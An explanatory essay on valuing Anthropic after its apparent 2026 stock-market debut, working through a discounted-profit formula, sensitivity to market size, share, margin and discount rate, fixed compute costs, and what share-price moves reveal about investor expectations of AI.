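A simple valuation multiplies the size of a company's future market by its share of that market and its profit margin, then converts the resulting profits into today's money:

V = M × s × m / [(k − h) × (1 + k)^n].

V is the company's value today, M is the whole market's yearly sales n years from now, s is the company's share of those sales, and m is its profit margin. The discount rate k is the yearly return investors require, and h is the rate at which profit grows after year n.

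Suppose that in five years customers spend $3 trillion a year on AI, or 15% of the middle estimate for the world's knowledge-work pay. If Anthropic has 20% of the market and a 32% margin, its profit is $192 billion a year. With a discount rate of 10% and later growth of 4%, the company is worth about $2 trillion today. Any one of the following changes would reduce that to about $1.5 trillion.

| Part of the valuation | Original assumption | New assumption |
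|---|---|---|
| Market size | $3 trillion | $2.25 trillion |
| Market share | 20% | 15% |
| Profit margin | 32% | 24% |
| Discount rate | 10% | 11.5% |

Better AI can enlarge the market by doing more of the work that customers will pay for, but it can raise a company's market share only if that company's models improve relative to its rivals'. Such a lead can also raise the company's margin, whereas competition from cheap models of similar quality reduces it. The discount rate depends mainly on interest rates and on how much risk investors will accept. AI capability affects it only indirectly, for example if expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates.

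A general improvement in AI can make a leading company less valuable. If every lab's models improve and the market grows by a fifth to $3.6 trillion, but competition cuts Anthropic's share to 15%, Anthropic's value falls from $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

Fixed costs make a company's value more sensitive to changes in expected sales. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of them. In the example, the company has $600 billion in sales and $408 billion in costs. If it couldn't reduce those costs, an 8% fall in sales would cut its profit, and so its value, by a quarter. So the drop in October needn't mean that investors had changed their minds much about AI.

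A high valuation is still evidence of what investors expect. The $2 trillion reached on the first morning was about 30 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so buyers must have expected much higher profits on average, though they needn't have thought those profits likely. A company with a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing also has an expected value of $2 trillion. An investor who thought human-level AI improbable could reasonably have paid the same price as one who expected steady sales of coding tools.

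The buyers may also have had reasons unrelated to profit. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes the analyst Lukas Muehlbauer, who thinks some of the demand may have come from investors afraid of missing a rare opportunity. The offering's 980 million shares were only about 5% of the company, so the opening price depended on a small part of its ownership.

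The change in a company's share price on the day it releases a model would be more informative than the company's total market value, provided researchers allowed for movements in the wider market. If Anthropic's shares rose 10% after it released a model while other technology shares stayed flat, investors probably thought the model was better than they had expected. But they might only have thought it was further ahead of OpenAI's models. Evidence of a general advance would be stronger if shares also rose in companies that buy AI but don't compete with Anthropic.
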